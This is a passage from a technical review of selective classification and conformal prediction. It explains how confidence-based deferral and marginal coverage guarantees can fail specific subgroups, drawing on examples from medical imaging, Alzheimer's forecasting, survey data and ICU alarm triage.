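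- On MultiNLI, accuracy rose in every group, but unevenly. When the system went from answering everything to answering half of all cases, the worst group went from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst went from 77% to 95%.

Deferral helped everyone on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. Dropout gave similar results on all five datasets, though slightly worse overall and with a sharper fall on Waterbirds, so the problem is not specific to the softmax score.

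### How a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which is the confidence counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the system answers correctly if the margin is at least $\tau$, answers wrongly if it is at most $-\tau$, and defers everything in between. If $F(x)$ is the share of cases with a margin of at most $x$, the selective accuracy is

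$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

The numerator is the share of cases the system answers correctly, and the denominator is the share it answers at all. Each group has its own $F$, so each has its own curve.

Suppose margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each of two groups. The mean is 2 in the majority group, which makes up 90% of the cases, and −0.5 in the other. The table shows the result of raising the threshold from 0 to 1.

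| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answered cases | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy, majority | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy, minority | 30.9% | 17.8% |
| Answer rate, majority | 100% | 84.3% |
| Answer rate, minority | 100% | 37.5% |

At a threshold of 0, the model is right about 31 of every 100 people in the minority and wrong about 69. At a threshold of 1, it still answers for 7 of the people it was right about and 31 of those it was wrong about. It has deferred most of the minority, including more than three quarters of the correct predictions but only about half of the wrong ones. The minority's share of all errors among answered cases rises from 77% to 96%.

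A general rule lies behind this result. A small increase in the threshold removes some wrong answers, with margins near $-\tau$, and some correct ones, with margins near $\tau$. Accuracy rises if the wrong answers shrink by a larger fraction than the correct ones. With $f$ for the density of the margins, the condition is

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \ge \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

For the minority group at a threshold of 0, the two sides are 0.51 and 1.14. The system loses equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but it has fewer right answers to begin with, so it loses a larger share of them.

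Proposition 1 of Jones and colleagues states when this condition holds at every threshold. It applies to symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the mean, or equivalently that $f(x)/F(x)$ never rises as $x$ increases towards the mean. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. When margins follow such a distribution, accuracy that starts at 50% or more never falls as the threshold rises, and accuracy that starts below 50% never rises.

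In the proof, symmetry about the mean $\mu$ makes the right-hand side of the condition equal to $f/F$ at the point $2\mu-\tau$. When accuracy starts above 50%, $\mu$ is positive, so this point lies to the right of $-\tau$. If the threshold $\tau$ is at least $\mu$, the point does not lie beyond the mean, the ratio is no larger there than at $-\tau$, and the condition holds. If $\tau$ is smaller than $\mu$, the point lies beyond the mean, and a further step gives the same result. When accuracy starts below 50%, the point lies to the left of $-\tau$ and the inequality reverses.

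The proposition fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy starts below 50% and then falls. It also explains why earlier research found deferral reliable, since most models are right more than half the time on average and their margins often look roughly normal.

Many real margin distributions are lopsided. Proposition 2 covers some of them by skewing a symmetric distribution. If accuracy rises with the threshold for the symmetric version, it still rises after a skew to the right, towards confident correct answers, and if it falls, it still falls after a skew to the left. The proposition doesn't cover the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, which start above 50% accuracy but have a left skew of about 0.3. Their accuracy first rises and then falls as the system answers fewer cases, and Jones and colleagues left open the question of why such curves occur.

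*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a condition that applies to margins with any distribution. Selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every pair of confidence levels $a < b$, the cases between $a$ and $b$ are no more accurate than the cases above $b$. This follows because the accuracy above $a$ is a weighted average of those two accuracies. The condition can be tested on held-out data, but it describes the accuracy curve rather than predicting it. It can also hold for a population and fail for a group within it, as with the two normal distributions above.

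### Comparison with deferral that ignores groups

Even where deferral helps the worst group, it may help less than it should. Errors are more common in that group, so a system that defers errors more often than correct predictions ought to raise its accuracy fastest. Jones and colleagues turn this expectation into a benchmark, the group-agnostic reference. It answers exactly as many cases correctly and as many wrongly as the real system does, but draws them at random from all the correct and all the wrong predictions, whatever their group. Its overall accuracy is therefore identical. In group $g$, its accuracy is

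$$\tilde A_g = \frac{A_g\, r_C}{A_g\, r_C + (1-A_g)\, r_I}$$

where $A_g$ is the group's accuracy without deferral, $r_C$ is the share of all correct predictions that the system still answers, and $r_I$ is the same share for wrong predictions. In the example with the two normal distributions, a threshold of 1 keeps 84% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. Applying those shares to the minority would raise its accuracy from 30.9% to 51.1%. The real system lowers it to 17.8%.

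On all five datasets, the real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than this reference. Jones and colleagues also computed a best case, the Robin Hood reference, which did far better still. It keeps the same totals but assigns the correct answers to the worst group first and the wrong ones to the best group first. No operator could run either reference, since both require knowing the correct answers in advance.

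Proposition 3 shows why the group-agnostic reference is hard to match. Suppose the worst group and the other cases taken together both start with an accuracy above 50%. The worst group can keep up with the reference at every threshold only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1-A_{\text{others}}}{1-A_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $f(0)$ is the density of cases with almost no confidence, which the system defers first. If the model errs on 5% of the other cases and 30% of the worst group, the right-hand side is one sixth. Cases with almost no confidence must then be at least six times as common in the worst group as elsewhere. The larger the gap in accuracy, the harder this condition is to meet. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a group that meets it may still fall behind.

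If the two margin distributions have the same log-concave shape, the worst group can match the reference only if its margins are less spread out than the others'. On Waterbirds, they were more spread out. If the distributions differ only by a shift, as in the example, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold (Proposition 4). CheXpert-device comes close to this case, and its worst group fell well short of the reference at every threshold. In simulations with pairs of normal distributions, the worst group beat the reference in a minority of settings, mainly those where its margins had a small spread.

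### Groups defined by the correct answer

In all these experiments, a case's group depends on the correct diagnosis, as in "fluid but no device". An operator therefore cannot identify the group before the diagnosis is known, or set a separate threshold for it. A fall in a group's accuracy also does not prove that the confidence scores are wrong.

Suppose a model gives 900 people a 5% chance of fluid and 100 people a 60% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Of the 105 people with fluid, the model identifies 60, or 57%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.7, it answers only for the 900, predicts no fluid for all of them, and misses the 45 who have it. Overall accuracy rises from 91.5% to 95%, but accuracy among the people with fluid who get an answer falls to zero. Correcting the scores cannot help, because they are already correct. The hospital would need a model that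 extracts more information from the image, or a rule that treats a missed illness as worse than a false alarm.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions, without training them further. Their main confidence measure is the difference between a model's two highest raw scores. The table shows the error rates on Waterbirds when the descriptions were simply "waterbird" and "landbird".

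| Model | Error among answered, at target answer rates of 90%, 80% and 70% | Same, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 27.9%, 26.0%, 24.6% | 57.2%, 58.9%, 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | 37.2%, 36.2%, 34.7% | 73.0%, 76.7%, 78.6% |
| SigLIP | 14.6%, 12.2%, 10.3% | 51.2%, 52.3%, 52.7% |

With the simple descriptions, as the answer rate fell, error fell overall but rose in the worst group for all three models, though only slightly for SigLIP. When the descriptions named 200 bird species instead, the models became more accurate, and the worst group's error also fell with the answer rate, from 30.6% to 24.0% for OpenAI CLIP, for example. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because the worst group was wrong more than half the time with the simple descriptions and less than a third of the time with the species names. Even so, the worst group's error at the 80% target was clearly above the group-agnostic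 reference in five of the six combinations of model and description.

To test whether the background itself changes the confidence, Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same birds, at the same size and position, onto different backgrounds. With the species names, switching between land and water changed the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. Even among correct predictions, confidence separated birds on their usual background from those on the other type.

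The results were milder on NICO++, a set of photographs in 60 categories, where the groups are six settings such as grass, rock and dim light. For OpenAI CLIP, error in the worst setting fell from 18.0% to 6.6% when the target answer rate was lowered from 90% to 70%, and no model was clearly worse there than the reference. This may be partly because these groups do not depend on the correct answer. But NICO++ also has many more categories and no built-in pairing of category and background, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

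### Why pooled measures miss the problem

In the example with the two normal distributions, the pooled error AUROC is 0.83, which most evaluators would consider good. It is 0.96 within the majority but 0.34 within the minority, where an error has lower uncertainty than a correct prediction about two-thirds of the time. This barely affects the pooled AUROC because less than 3% of the pairs it compares have both cases from the minority.

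A pooled error AUROC also depends on the mix of groups. In the example of groups A and B, changing the split from 900 and 100 to 500 and 500 raises the pooled AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75, although the model and its scores have not changed and the ranking within each group is still no better than chance. At a hospital where all patients belonged to group B, the AUROC would be 0.5.

The mix of groups can even determine which of two scores looks better. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks perfectly within each of three groups but gives almost all cases in one group higher values than those in the next. With equal-sized groups, its pooled AUROC is 0.67, lower than that of a score with an AUROC of only 0.71 within every group. A pooled figure can therefore hide good ranking within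 groups as well as bad.

They looked for such reversals in 11,019 published answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B, comparing 35 uncertainty methods in pairs. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one method won on all four question sets but lost on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after they adjusted each method's scores to have similar distributions on every question set, which suggests that the reversals came from comparisons between question sets. Reversals were rarer for an image classifier tested on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs. Of 14 comparisons in which one score had won for all 15 kinds of damage, 10 held for every possible mixture, one reversed and three remained undecided. The mixtures that produce a reversal need not resemble any real population, so these counts show that reversals are possible but don't measure how often they occur in practice.

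For the same reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled AUROC only for completeness. It links the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed AURC, which has a similar weakness. Selective error can fall simply because the system answers fewer cases from a weak group. In the example with the two normal distributions, raising the threshold to 1 lowers the overall selective error from 9.0% to 4.0%, while the minority shrinks from 10% of the answered cases to 4.7%. If its share had stayed at 10%, with the same error rates in each group, the overall error would have been 8.4%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from answering fewer minority cases,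 and those the system still answers have a higher error rate than before.

For groups A and B pooled, the AURC is 0.052, compared with 0.085 for random deferral. Within each group, the AURC is the same as random deferral would give: 0.05 in A and 0.40 in B. Deferring by uncertainty therefore beats random deferral on the pooled data but not within either group.

Better pooled measures do not solve this. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* criticises AURC for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence, and proposes a variant, AUGRC, that weights each error by its place in the ranking. This corrects the weighting but still does not account for which group the errors affect. Sahoo and colleagues compared their main score with a simpler one, the highest raw value alone. The main score had the better AUGRC in all nine of their tests. On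 Waterbirds with the simple descriptions, however, it gave the worst group a higher error rate for all three models. For OpenAI CLIP at the 80% target, that rate was 58.9% with the main score and 51.2% with the simpler one.

### Why recalibration does not change the ranking

Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores cannot fix a ranking error, overall or within a group. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that such recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude that it also leaves selective accuracy unchanged at any given answer rate.

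Some common calibration methods change the ranking slightly. With more than two categories, temperature scaling can change the order of cases, because the highest softmax probability depends on all the raw values. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it greatly reduced ECE but barely changed the ranking. Histogram binning, which gives all cases in a range of scores the same value, can make the ranking worse by creating ties. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), it was the best method for calibration but lowered the error AUROC in most cases.

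Recalibrating each group separately can change which group the system defers first, but it cannot reorder the cases within a group if each adjustment preserves order. Groups A and B are already calibrated, so they need no adjustment. In the example with the two normal distributions, the true chance that a minority prediction is right falls as confidence rises, from 50% at a confidence of 0 to 27% at 1 and 12% at 2. Correct scores would have to reverse the order. Isotonic regression cannot do that, so it would give everyone in the minority the same value, 31%.

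Improving the ranking requires a different score or a different model. Rabanser and Papernot found that deep ensembles improved the ranking most in their tests, but they measured this only over all cases together. Jones and colleagues reduced the differences between groups by retraining their networks with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-off group.

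## Prediction sets and error guarantees that hold only on average

The guarantee of a conformal prediction set is only marginal. It limits the total number of misses, not how they fall on different groups.

Let $\alpha$ be the overall miss rate and $p$ a group's share of the population. If every miss falls in that group, its set coverage is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{p}$$

If prediction sets miss 10% of the time overall, their coverage can drop to 50% in a group that makes up 20% of the population, and to zero in a group that makes up 10%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's intervals could be right for 95% of all patients and still wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time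 for older patients.

Ordinary differences between groups can come close to the worst case. Suppose the errors of a blood pressure forecast are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for 80% of patients and 15 mmHg for the other 20%. The simplest conformal method adds the same margin to every forecast. A margin of 11.9 mmHg either way contains the true blood pressure for 90% of all patients, but for 98% of the first group and 57% of the second. Reaching 90% in each group would take margins of 8.2 mmHg for the first and 24.7 mmHg for the second. Deferring patients with wide intervals would not help the second group, because every interval has the same width.

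### Why no method can be valid for every individual

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each patient, given that patient's features $x$:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every population and almost every } x$$

Any method that meets this condition must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every $x$, except at exact values that recur in the population. Barber and colleagues restate this theorem and credit it to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

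The reason is that a finite sample cannot rule out a rare exception. Suppose a researcher calibrates a method on 1,000 patients and gets a reasonable interval for a new one. A second population could be identical, except that patients almost exactly like the new one respond to the drug quite differently. If such patients are rare enough, a sample of 1,000 will almost never include one, so the researcher gets the same data and the same interval. To be valid in both populations, the interval must also contain the unusual response. That response could be any number, so the interval must usually contain every number.

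Methods can approach the individual guarantee as the sample grows if outcomes change smoothly with the features, but this smoothness is an extra assumption about the population. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome of people with given features. The theorem does not rule out guarantees for groups defined by features that many people share, such as sex or blood type.

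A weaker aim is to keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A developer can achieve this by lowering the overall miss rate to $\alpha\delta$. Even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. For example, to get 95% coverage this way in every group with at least 10% of the population, the developer would give everyone a 99.5% interval.

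The main new theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that no method can do substantially better. Let $L(1-a)$ be the shortest average length that gives overall coverage of $1-a$ when the population is fully known. If no exact combination of features recurs, any method that covers all such groups has

$$\text{expected length} \;\ge\; \inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L(1-c\alpha\delta)$$

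Setting $c=1$ gives the length of the simple solution. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to a variant that gives some people, chosen at random, an empty set and everyone else a wider interval. If errors are normal with the same spread for everybody, the bound equals the length of a 99.5% interval. That is 43% longer than a 95% interval, and everybody gets the extra width although no group needs it.

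The difficulty comes from requiring coverage for every conceivable group, including arbitrary sets of people with nothing in common. Useful intervals are possible if the developer names the groups in advance. The method of Barber and colleagues computes a cutoff for each sufficiently large named group that a person belongs to, and uses the largest cutoff. How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of people that the collection can divide in every possible way. With $n$ labelled cases, the intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$. If a slightly stricter version of the VC dimension reaches $2n+2$, the bound above applies again. Groups of similar patients, defined as everyone within some distance of a point in $d$ features, have a VC dimension of only $d+1$.

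### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how prediction bands for Alzheimer's disease work in high-risk groups. The data came from 400 people in ADNI, a long-running study of the disease, and 658 in OASIS-3, a similar study. Two forecasting models used only each person's first visit to predict biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. One model, a latent ODE, simulates how a patient changes over time, and the other, a normalizing flow, learns the joint distribution of the outcomes. A later visit counted as covered only if every measurement audited at that visit fell inside the band.

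The nine attributes were sex, age, education, race, diagnosis, two measures of severity, whether a person carries the risk gene variant APOE4, and how many copies they carry. Before looking at the results, the researchers chose the highest-risk group for each attribute, such as people over 80. Sex has no obvious high-risk group, so they picked men by convention. OASIS-3 has no separate diagnosis attribute, which leaves 17 combinations of study and attribute. With two models and two targets (90% and 95%), that makes 68 tests.

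The paper compares two standard methods. The pooled band uses one cutoff for all patients. Separate calibration, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each group its own cutoff, based only on that group's calibration cases. At least one of the two methods fell more than a point short of the target in 57 of the 68 tests. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to the pooled band, but the detailed results show that the pooled band failed in 44% of the tests and separate calibration in 71%.

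The table gives set coverage for the flow model on ADNI.

| High-risk group | Test visits | Pooled, target 90% | Separate, target 90% | Pooled, target 95% | Separate, target 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 97.1% | 92.2% |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 94.5% | 76.4% |
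| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 95.6% | 57.8% |
| Low score on a cognitive test (MMSE below 24) | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 95.6% | 66.7% |
| Severe dementia rating (CDR-SB above 4) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% |

Separate calibration failed worst in the small groups. For non-White patients, the pooled band covered more than it needed to, but the separately calibrated band fell 12 points short of the 95% target. The figures for the smallest groups are imprecise. The 57.8% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 78%.

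### Rarity and heavy tails

Separate calibration fails in small groups for a reason that simple counting explains. Suppose a group has $n$ calibration patients, and the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest of their errors. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and the band covers the patient if the error takes one of the first $k$. The chance of coverage is therefore

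$$\frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad k = \min\bigl(\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\; n\bigr)$$

Even when the cutoff is the largest observed error, coverage cannot exceed $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration patients. The limit is 83% with 5 patients, 90% with 9 and 95% with 19. In the audit, a typical group had about 17 calibration visits for each forecast date, just too few for a 95% band. Across 1,346 such groups, observed coverage for the flow model on ADNI differed from the formula by 0.2 percentage points on average.

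Conformal prediction conventionally gives a group with too few patients an infinitely wide band. This preserves the guarantee but is useless to a doctor, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed error instead. That choice therefore explains part of the failure of separate calibration. Nineteen patients are enough to meet the guarantee, but only on average over possible calibration samples. About one sample in seven would give a band that covers fewer than 90% of new patients, because the chance that all 19 errors fall among the smallest 90% of errors across all patients is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%.

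The pooled band has plenty of data but can be too narrow for a group with more large errors, as in the blood pressure example. If $F_a(t)$ is the share of group $a$ with an error of at most $t$, and $q$ is the pooled cutoff, the group's coverage is $F_a(q)$. A larger sample makes the estimate of $q$ more precise but does not change $F_a(q)$. When the researchers enlarged the pooled calibration set, coverage of APOE4 carriers at the 90% target fell from 88.9% to 86.2%. Among groups with enough calibration data, those with a higher ratio of their own cutoff to the pooled one tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.83.

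Raising the target from 90% to 95% makes small group size a bigger problem, because a group then needs 19 patients instead of 9. But it tends to help a group with heavy tails, because it widens the pooled band. For people over 80, the pooled band's coverage fell 4.6 points short when the target was 90%, but exceeded the target when it was 95%.

The pooled band's coverage fell short of the target by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9) and 0.0 points in groups defined by sex, age, education or race (−1.9 to 1.7). The zero average does not show that the band works for every demographic group, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Coverage was about 5 points too low for people over 80 and up to 9 points too low for those with little education, but it was above the target for non-White patients in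 ADNI.

### Pooling calibration data, with a floor

To repair both problems, Zhong and colleagues kept a separate cutoff for each group but gave it more data. They divided the patients into ten parts and trained a model for each part without using its patients. To calibrate the band for one part, they used errors from the other nine, each from a model that had not trained on that patient. This raised the typical group from 17 calibration visits to 78. They then set a floor so that no group's cutoff could fall below the pooled one:

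$$q_a^* = \max(q_a,\; q_{\text{pooled}})$$

The repair met the target in 91% of the tests. At the 95% target, coverage rose from 72.5% to 95.0% for people with a severe dementia rating and from 57.8% to 93.3% for those with two copies of APOE4. The median band was 1.2 times as wide as a reference band, up from 1.1 times for the original pooled band. For people with severe dementia, the 90% band was 2.1 times as wide, so a correct band may be too wide to guide treatment.

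The repair also weakens the mathematical guarantee. Because it combines errors from ten different models, the guaranteed overall coverage falls from $1-\alpha$ to slightly less than $1-2\alpha$. For a band with a 90% target, the guarantee is just under 80%, although the observed coverage was close to 90%.

Patients with combinations of risks remained difficult to cover. For APOE4 carriers with severe dementia, the pooled band had 64% coverage against a 90% target, and a cutoff for all APOE4 carriers raised this only to 73%. A cutoff for the exact combination had about 12 calibration visits to draw on, even after pooling. At the 95% target, the full repair reached 91% coverage.

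### When separate calibration widens the gap

In the Pew survey study, separate calibration did not narrow the coverage gap between groups, even though the groups were larger. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (May 2026) built 90% prediction sets for how 4,591 Americans expected AI to affect society, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. It compared pooled calibration with separate calibration in 12 groups defined by race and education, over 100 random splits of the data. With the XGBoost model, pooled calibration covered 90.5% of people overall, but the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 points. With separate calibration, the gap averaged 14.7 points and the sets were slightly larger.

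Averaging coverage over the 100 divisions before comparing groups changes the result. Coverage under the pooled method then ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people of Asian or other origin with some college education. Separate calibration narrowed the range to 89.7%–93.5% and raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5%. It therefore reduced the lasting differences between groups but added random variation to each calibration, which an organisation that calibrates only once would face.

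The groups had 32 to 355 calibration respondents, well above the minimum of 9 for a 90% target. But a cutoff's coverage still varies from one calibration sample to another, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for 32 people and 1.6 for 355. Small test groups add more chance variation, so each division would show a sizeable gap even if the groups' true coverage were equal. This inflates both average gaps, but it does not explain why separate calibration had the larger one.

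A compromise moves each group's cutoff towards the pooled one:

$$q_g^{\text{reg}} = w_g\, q_g + (1-w_g)\, q_{\text{pooled}}, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g+50}$$

The smallest group's own cutoff gets a weight of 0.39, and the largest group's gets 0.88. This weighting gave a gap of 13.3 points, practically the same as pooled calibration, and has no formal guarantee. The study found one case where separate calibration clearly helped, reducing the gap from 13.8 to 10.9 points for a baseline that ignores all information about the respondent. The study suggests that such a model's errors are distributed similarly across groups, so the cutoffs need little adjustment.

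Both the Alzheimer's audit and the Pew study found that separate calibration is unreliable with few cases. In the audit, adding calibration data stabilised the cutoffs and restored coverage in most groups. In the Pew study, the researchers stabilised the cutoffs only by moving them towards the pooled value, which also brings back part of the pooled method's bias.

### Guarantees on the error rate

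A guarantee on selective error, the error rate among answered cases, also holds only on average. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, September 2026) studied 5,037 alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of them false. Its system keeps an alarm, silences it or defers it for review. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine.

To choose the threshold for silencing alarms, they counted how many genuine alarms each candidate threshold would silence in a calibration sample. They then computed an upper confidence limit for each candidate's error rate, making the limit stricter to account for the number of candidates tried. Among the thresholds whose limit was below 5%, they chose the one that silenced the most false alarms.

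About 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse signal. Of the 213 of these that were silenced, 16 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all signals were present. The error rate without a pulse signal was 2.6 times as high and exceeded the 5% limit, although the overall rate did not. Even if 137 of the 213 had been genuine, with the other 180 errors unchanged, the overall rate would still have been within the limit.

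The counts come from three training runs that reuse the same alarms, so they are less informative than 16 independent errors. The rate in the group was 4.8%, 9.2% and 8.0% in the three runs. With a 10% limit, it was also higher than the rate for complete signals in all three runs. These rates describe only silenced alarms, so they do not show that a genuine alarm without a pulse signal is more likely to be silenced.

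A separate guarantee for this group would need much more data. With 59 candidate thresholds, the method would need at least 138 silenced alarms from the group in the calibration sample, none of them genuine, to certify a 5% limit. The sample held 1,555 alarms, of which only about 93 would lack a pulse signal. Syed and Yasaei point out that a hospital could refuse to silence any alarms in this group. The group is small and easy to recognise, so this rule would be easy to apply and would leave few extra alarms sounding.

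### Overlapping groups

Separate calibration also requires groups that do not overlap, but a patient can be over 80 and carry APOE4. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by rewriting the individual guarantee as a condition on weighted averages:

$$E\Bigl[f(X)\bigl(\mathbf 1\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0$$

If this holds only for constant functions $f$, coverage is correct on average. Requiring it for every function would make coverage correct for every individual, which is impossible in practice. A developer can instead require it for functions that equal 1 inside a chosen group and 0 outside it, which makes coverage correct in each chosen group.

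Their method replaces the single cutoff with a sum of adjustments $\beta_G$, one for each group $G$ that a person belongs to. It fits them by minimising the pinball loss, which for an error $S$ and cutoff $g$ is

$$\ell(g,S) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(S-g) & \text{if } S \ge g \\ \alpha(g-S) & \text{if } S < g \end{cases}$$

Slightly raising one group's adjustment increases the loss at a rate of $\alpha$ for each member below the cutoff and decreases it at a rate of $1-\alpha$ for each member above it. These effects balance when the loss is at its minimum, leaving a share $\alpha$ of the group above the cutoff. This holds for all the groups at once, even if they overlap. The method also includes the new case in the fit, trying each possible value of its unknown answer, so that it is treated exactly like the calibration cases.

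With $m$ groups and $n$ calibration cases, Gibbs and colleagues prove that

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage in } G \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

The upper limit assumes that errors vary continuously. With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, a group with 5% of the population gets between 90% and 94% coverage. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out very wide sets. A version that randomizes the sets gives exactly 90% coverage. If there are more adjustments than calibration cases, the unrestricted method returns an interval containing every number, as the impossibility theorem suggests.

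Zhong, Wang and colleagues applied this method to the Alzheimer's data and got nearly the same coverage as with their own repair, but its bands were wider for clinical-risk groups. With the flow model at the 95% target, its bands were 1.68 times the reference width, compared with 1.42 times for their repair. With the latent ODE at the 90% target, the widths were 2.35 and 1.48 times the reference. Part of that second difference arises because their repair also covered slightly less, 89.8% compared with 91.5%. For demographic groups, neither method consistently gave narrower bands.

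### Calibration without group labels

Hospitals do not always record the attributes that define a group, or know which groups matter. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (October 2026), propose a method that needs no group labels. It learns a few typical error distributions $F_1, \ldots, F_K$ and, for each case $x$, weights $w_k(x)$ that mix them:

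$$\hat F(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, F_k(s)$$

The method converts each error $s$ into its percentile in this mixture and then applies one pooled cutoff to the percentiles. In cases where large errors are common, a large error can have a low percentile, so these cases get larger sets. If the mixtures were exactly right, coverage would be 90% in every group.

In practice, the firm guarantee still holds only on average over the whole population. For a group $G$, the researchers prove coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\Delta_G$, where $\Delta_G$ is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of percentiles in the group and in the whole population. If the learned mixtures fit a group badly, $\Delta_G$ can be large, which weakens the guarantee for that group.

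They compared the method with pooled calibration, with calibration for every combination of attributes, and with a localised method that calibrates on similar cases. The first figure in each table cell is the average distance of group coverage from 90%, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of answers in a set.

| Dataset | Pooled | Every combination | Localised | Stochastic grouping |
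|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heart diagnoses | 14.5; 2.31 | 6.0; 3.34 | 4.5; 2.54 | 4.2; 2.23 |
| Nursery school applications | 20.4; 2.17 | 15.5; 2.85 | 13.5; 1.22 | 11.8; 1.09 |
| MIMIC-IV hospital records | 27.1; 1.23 | 19.7; 2.80 | 1.7; 1.35 | 0.8; 1.11 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7; 2.89 | 11.6; 3.87 | 8.1; 2.31 | 6.2; 2.22 |

Stochastic grouping had the smallest gap and the smallest sets among these four methods on every dataset. Small sets are more useful, since a set that lists nearly every diagnosis gives a doctor little help. But some results for the other methods are hard to explain. Calibrating every combination should keep each group's coverage at 90% or above, and coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the average distance from 90% should be at most about 10 points. The distance was larger on three of the four datasets, which suggests very small test groups or a problem with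 the comparison.

By the same arithmetic, the new method's average distance of 11.8 points on the nursery data means that at least one group had coverage below about 78%, even though overall coverage was 91.7%. The researchers could detect this only because they had group labels for the test data, which the method itself does not use.

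## What happens to each group after cases are deferred to people

A person whose case the model defers still gets a decision, and that decision can also be wrong. For a group $g$, let $a_g$ be the answer rate, $s_g$ the selective error and $h_g$ the error rate of human reviewers on the group's deferred cases. The group's final error is

$$E_g = a_g\, s_g + (1-a_g)\, h_g$$

Suppose a model errs on 20% of a group's cases if it answers all of them. With deferral, it answers 60% of them and errs on 10% of those. If reviewers err on 15% of the rest, the group's final error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15%, or 12%. If reviewers err on 40% of the rest, the final error rate is 22%, which is worse than without deferral. The selective error, which covers only the cases the model answers, is 10% either way, so it can't be used to tell the two situations apart.

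Whether deferral helps depends on how often the model would have been wrong on the deferred cases, $m_g$. In the example that rate is 35%, because 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% gives the original 20%. Deferral changes the group's error by

$$(1-a_g)(h_g - m_g)$$

so it helps only if reviewers err less than the model on that group's deferred cases. The reviewers' average accuracy does not settle this, because deferred cases tend to be harder and reviewers may do worse with some groups, such as patients whose language they do not speak.

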